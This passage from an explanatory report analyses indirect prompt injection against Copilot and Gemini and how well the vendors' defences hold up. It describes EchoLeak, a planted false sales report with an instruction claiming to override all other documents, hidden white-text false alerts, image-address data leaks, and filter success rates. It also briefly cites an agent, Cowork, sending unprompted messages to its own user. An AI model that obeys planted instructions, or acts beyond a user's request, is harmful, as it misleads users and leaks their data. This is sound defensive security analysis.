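Judging each effect separately can also be misleading, as it was with Rehberger's invisible characters. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) argues more generally that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

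The vendors are probably right that no single patch would have fixed the problems in Martin and Yeung's report, but that doesn't mean their users were safe. The word "intended" also doesn't fit a false alert that Google certainly did not want. The researchers' case is strongest when the attacker is an outsider and weaker when the attacker is an employee like Eve, who is already allowed to save files on the shared drive and whom the company can discipline. An experiment could settle part of the argument by comparing how many people obey a false alert in the side panel with how many obey the same alert in an email.

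Google's practice has since moved somewhat closer to the researchers' position. Gavish writes that Google now collects publicly disclosed attacks, reproduces them and assigns each new vulnerability to an owner. Disclosing the Cancun email today might therefore lead to some improvement, but it would probably still earn no reward.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

The demonstrations were researchers' tests, and the official statements about particular flaws report no criminal use. Reddy and Gujral write that no real-world breach through prompt injection had been confirmed before EchoLeak, and they cite Microsoft as having found no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak itself. Google said much the same about 0DIN's false warning. For the font leak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 21 March 2026, two days after Microsoft published the flaw, so that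 entry can't reflect anything learned later. Microsoft marks CVE-2026-26164 as not exploited and less likely to be exploited.

The records also include an EPSS score, a statistical forecast of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It was about 0.6 percent for the font leak on 1 October 2026 and 0.8 percent for CVE-2026-26164 in August. These scores add little because Microsoft had already changed its own servers, so the chance should be close to zero if the fixes work. EPSS also doesn't measure whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

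A statement that nobody has seen an attack is reliable only if the search was thorough. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that manipulation of AI assistants can leave "little or no obvious trace" and that attempts can go unnoticed without proper logging. Microsoft could look for EchoLeak more easily than its customers could, because the stolen text passed through its Teams service and it could in principle have searched that service's logs for unusual addresses. Reddy and Gujral report Microsoft's conclusion but not how it searched.

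The statements are also more reassuring about leaks than about false answers. Microsoft closed EchoLeak before Aim described it in public, so a criminal would have had to find the same chain independently. But Martin and Yeung published their instructions after Google had declined to fix the problem, and anyone could copy them. A victim would probably report the false password page without mentioning that the warning had come from Gemini. The email would still look harmless, because its instructions were in white text.

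## How well do the defences work?

Microsoft (2025) divides its protections against indirect prompt injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes attacks less likely to work but can miss some. A deterministic defence applies a fixed rule that stops a particular attack every time, even if the model follows the planted instructions. For example, Microsoft removed clickable links from Copilot's diagrams. It prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting planted instructions deterministically is still an open research problem.

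Most of the fixed rules in Copilot and Gemini apply late in the process, to links, images and actions. They can stop a leak, but they don't catch a false answer that is only text. Nearly all the defences that might prevent a false answer are probabilistic.

The table shows where each company's defences act. The entries for Google come from its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) and from Gavish's April 2026 update.

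| Stage | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Classifier, marking of untrusted text | Classifiers, reminders around the text |
| Model | Defensive standing instructions | Training to ignore planted instructions |
| Answer | Blocks images and some links | Removes outside images and suspicious links |
| Action | The user approves, for example, sending a draft | The user approves risky steps; rules limit which actions may follow others |
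| Access | Sensitivity labels, data loss prevention rules | No administrator settings listed |

### Filters on incoming text

Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. Google trained its classifiers partly on attacks that outside researchers had reported for rewards. When Gemini leaves out a suspicious email or refuses to answer, the user sees a notice with a link to a help page. Without the notice, an answer with a missing source would look complete.

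Gavish explains that Google keeps the classifiers current by generating many variants of each new attack, retraining on some and testing on the rest. Its staff also simulate attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without each defence. This is a sensible way to measure a defence, but Google has not published the results. The only figure it gives is a 75 percent increase in synthetic data generation, which does not show how many attacks get through.

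*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on Prompt Shields. It reports a public contest, run mostly by Microsoft's own researchers, to attack a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant then sent a particular message. The 839 participants knew which defences they faced and made 461,640 attempts. Text classifiers caught only 60 to 68 percent of attacks, while a language model prompted to act as a judge caught 99.4 percent. In general, tests have found that filters stop far fewer attacks when attackers adapt to them than when the attacks come from a fixed test set.

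The contest was harder on the filters than ordinary use would be, since participants got feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failures, while a stranger emailing a company learns much less. But the organisers let the classifiers wrongly flag up to 5 percent of harmless messages, a high rate for an office assistant. If each question retrieved ten emails, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Even at 1 percent, roughly one question in ten would lose a genuine source. A vendor therefore has to set its filter to flag fewer messages, which lets more attacks through. Microsoft's guidance for organisations, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists false alarms, delay and computing cost among the drawbacks of layered defences.

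### Marking text as untrusted

Microsoft's spotlighting changes how a document looks to the model, so that the model can tell it from the user's request. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Spotlighting has three versions. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the document, datamarking puts a special character between the words, and encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

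Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on GPT models from 2023. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5, but an attacker who learned the delimiter could copy it. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent when the model summarised documents, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for stronger models.

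The 2024 tests of spotlighting used 1,000 synthetic documents, and every attack tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reported much weaker results on Gemini 2.0. Spotlighting and two other prompt-based defences were only marginally successful, even against attacks that were not designed to beat them. These attacks were stronger than the 2024 ones because software had refined their wording over many attempts, and they aimed to make Gemini copy a passport number into a shared calendar event. The low attack success rates from 2024 probably reflect the simplicity of the test attacks more than how well spotlighting would work against a determined attacker.

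Microsoft says it uses spotlighting internally, and it also offers the technique to developers as part of Prompt Shields. It does not say which version, if any, Copilot uses.

A warning placed after the untrusted text worked much better in the Google DeepMind tests. It told the model not to reveal private information, and held the strongest adaptive attack on Gemini 2.0 to a 10.8 percent success rate in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues point out that such a warning could stop users from sending personal details to someone they trust. They also suspect it suits their simple test, in which the attacker needed only one extra action. The reminders Google uses in Gemini are similar but more general, telling the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions in the content.

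### Training the model

Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions. Shi and colleagues wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and calendars, then used software to generate attacks that worked in them. They paired each successful attack with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. Gemini 2.5 was the first version trained on such pairs.

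The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for attempts to steal a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
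|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which writes ordinary language | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic, which also writes ordinary language | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The training nearly eliminated attacks that relied on random-looking text. It did much less against attacks in ordinary language, which the demonstrations on Copilot and Gemini used. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar columns are a better guide to unfamiliar situations. In those columns, the strongest attack method still succeeded almost every time.

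Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack's success rate from 94.6 percent to 6.2 percent. The warning alone had held the same attack to 10.8 percent on the older model, so it seems to account for most of the protection in this test.

These figures are for the model without the filters and rules that Google adds in its products, and Google has since released several newer models. Gavish writes that further training has made attacks less successful, but again gives no numbers. Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that a more capable model is safer.

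There is some evidence that newer models can resist prompt injection well. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones from their contest. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini, but only ten (2 percent) worked on the larger GPT-5.2. That is a real improvement, though nobody had adapted the attacks to GPT-5.2.

### Links, images and approvals

Google wrote in 2025 that EchoLeak was "not applicable" to the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace because they do not display images from outside addresses. The same month, Noma reported a data leak through images in Gemini Enterprise, which Google's statement did not cover.

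Gemini also replaces suspicious links with a note that it has removed them. It identifies them using Safe Browsing, Google's service for recognising dangerous sites. Safe Browsing may not yet recognise a site that an attacker set up that morning, and a false alert that gives only a phone number contains no link to remove.

Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported flaw as well as the flaw itself. EchoLeak still got past Copilot's rules by using an unusual notation and an approved Microsoft service, because fixed rules are reliable only against the routes their designers thought of.

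By April 2026 Google was managing its fixed rules centrally so it could change them faster than it could retrain a model. These rules include what Gavish calls tool chaining policies, which presumably limit which actions may follow one another. Such a policy could have addressed Miggo's calendar attack, which combined two permitted actions. Google has not published the rules, so it is unknown whether any of them covers that combination.

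Some actions need the user's approval. Gemini may ask for confirmation before it deletes a calendar event, which would let the user stop one of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. The Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) objects that people tire of confirmation prompts and that an attacker can trick them into agreeing. Asking only about risky steps reduces the fatigue, but then the vendor has to judge correctly which steps are risky. Cowork's unprompted messages to its own user show how that judgement can go wrong.

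### Settings for administrators

Administrators can reduce what an attacker could steal. In Microsoft 365 they can put sensitivity labels such as "confidential" on files and write data loss prevention rules that stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. Text that never reaches the model cannot leak through it, however the attacker words the instructions. But employees then lose Copilot's help with the files where they may want it most, and the protection depends on the files being labelled correctly.

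Other settings limit how much of an attacker's text can reach the assistant. Tighter sharing rules and the block on external email keep out some text from outsiders. Restricting the assistant's search to approved sites keeps out stray files from inside the company, provided that few people can edit those sites. These settings help against both false answers and leaks, while most of the rules on links and images help only against leaks. However, they also leave the assistant with less information to draw on.

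### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

In information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, software attaches labels to data, carries them along when it combines data, and checks them before any important action. Costa and colleagues applied it to AI agents in a system called FIDES, which labels every piece of text in two ways.

An integrity label records whether the text is trusted or who could have written it, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. For integrity, anyone who could have written to either document counts as a possible author of the summary.

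Ordinary program code, which does not follow instructions in planted text, applies two rules. The agent may take an important action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision, and it may send data somewhere only if everyone who can read the data there is allowed to.

Applied naively, the first rule would stop an agent from doing much after reading a single outside email. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes decisions. Suppose a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

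1. The main model asks for the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted text and gives the model only placeholders for it.
2. The main model asks a second model, which cannot use any tools, to summarise the stored text. FIDES stores the summary too.
3. The main model sends the colleague a message containing the placeholder for the summary, and FIDES fills in the text.

A planted instruction reaches only the second model, so it cannot change the recipient or add another message. It can still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the second model return an empty summary.

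Sometimes the next step depends on the content of the emails, such as whether one contains a meeting request. The main model can then send the second model a question that it can answer only with yes or no. An attacker might cause the wrong answer but cannot pass on further instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded, and none did with the rules in place. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

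| Setting | No defence | Rules without hiding | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks on average than the same rules without hiding. But FIDES lowers the average completion rate across the four settings from about 84 percent with no defence to 50 percent. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and current models might do better.

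The zero also needs qualification, because the benchmark's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, which the researchers reclassified after inspecting them. The kinds of result they set aside included attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality. Excluding these is reasonable for a study of agents, but it would also exclude ConfusedPilot's false sales figures. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the parts of the data that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing which parts an attack will use.

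Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, works in much the same way. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as using one model to write a plan from the user's request alone, a second model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text, and a program to track where each piece of data came from and check every action. The checks use capabilities, the idea Hardy proposed for his compiler. For example, an instruction in a retrieved file might change a recipient's address, but the program would not send the data there.

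CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, according to the same source. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting and other simpler defences but completed modestly fewer tasks.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL is publicly known to run in Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Workspace. Microsoft lists FIDES among the research behind its next generation of defences and recommends information-flow control to organisations that build their own assistants. On the personal blog *Sunday Coffee & Code*, Harris (2026) mentions a version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. At Google, Shi and colleagues suggest CaMeL as a possible complement to training, but neither of the two Google accounts of Workspace's defences mentions it.

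### A planted sales report, defence by defence

In an example from ConfusedPilot, Eve saves a false sales report on the shared drive, with a sentence claiming that it overrides all other documents, and Bob asks Copilot about fleece jacket sales. Suppose she also plants an instruction to put something from Bob's private files in the address of an image. The table compares the defences' likely effects on the false figures and on the leak, based on how each defence works.

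| Defence | False sales figures | Leak of Bob's data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Stops them if it flags the report | Stops it if it flags the report |
| Spotlighting or training | May stop them | May stop it |
| Removing outside images and links | No effect | Stops it on the routes covered |
| Asking the user to approve actions | No effect | No effect, as displaying an answer needs no approval |
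| Blocking Copilot from labelled files | No effect, or makes them worse | Protects the labelled files |
| Searching only sites Eve cannot edit | Stops them | Stops it |
| Information-flow control as in FIDES | No effect | Stops it if the rules also cover what an answer displays |

A label could make things worse because a company might mark Alice's genuine memo confidential. If a rule then kept Copilot from reading the memo, Eve's report would be the only source left, and she would no longer need the overriding sentence.

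The sentence is also hard for spotlighting to counter, which tells the model not to obey instructions in a document. One wording that RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried says that the report contains the most recent information and that everything else is out of date. The first half is a claim, so a model that correctly ignored instructions in the report might still treat it as true.

FIDES does not block the false figures because Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and check only the agent's actions. They note that a designer could check answers as well. Stopping the leak in this example would require that, because the data leaves when Bob's browser displays the image. A stricter rule could keep untrusted text out of answers altogether, but if every file an ordinary employee can edit counted as untrusted, Copilot would have very little left to search.

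A less strict option would be to show Bob the integrity label. Eve can write her report so that the model does not cite it, but she cannot remove a label that ordinary code attaches. The label would list Eve among the people who may have influenced the answer. It would also list everyone else whose text reached the model, so Bob might soon stop reading it. Nobody has tested whether showing the label would help.

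All of these defences have trouble with documents whose instructions the user does want followed, such as the company's guide to summarising sales reports. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give this as a reason against a language model that takes retrieved data through a separate channel and never acts on it. Similarly, many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following its instructions, and the rules blocked them as intended.

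Labels that record who can edit a file could be a partial defence. If only Alice and Bob can edit the guide, the system could let Copilot follow its instructions when working for Bob, while treating Eve's report only as data. This depends on the company keeping its editing permissions accurate, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that mistakes in access settings are very common in large companies.
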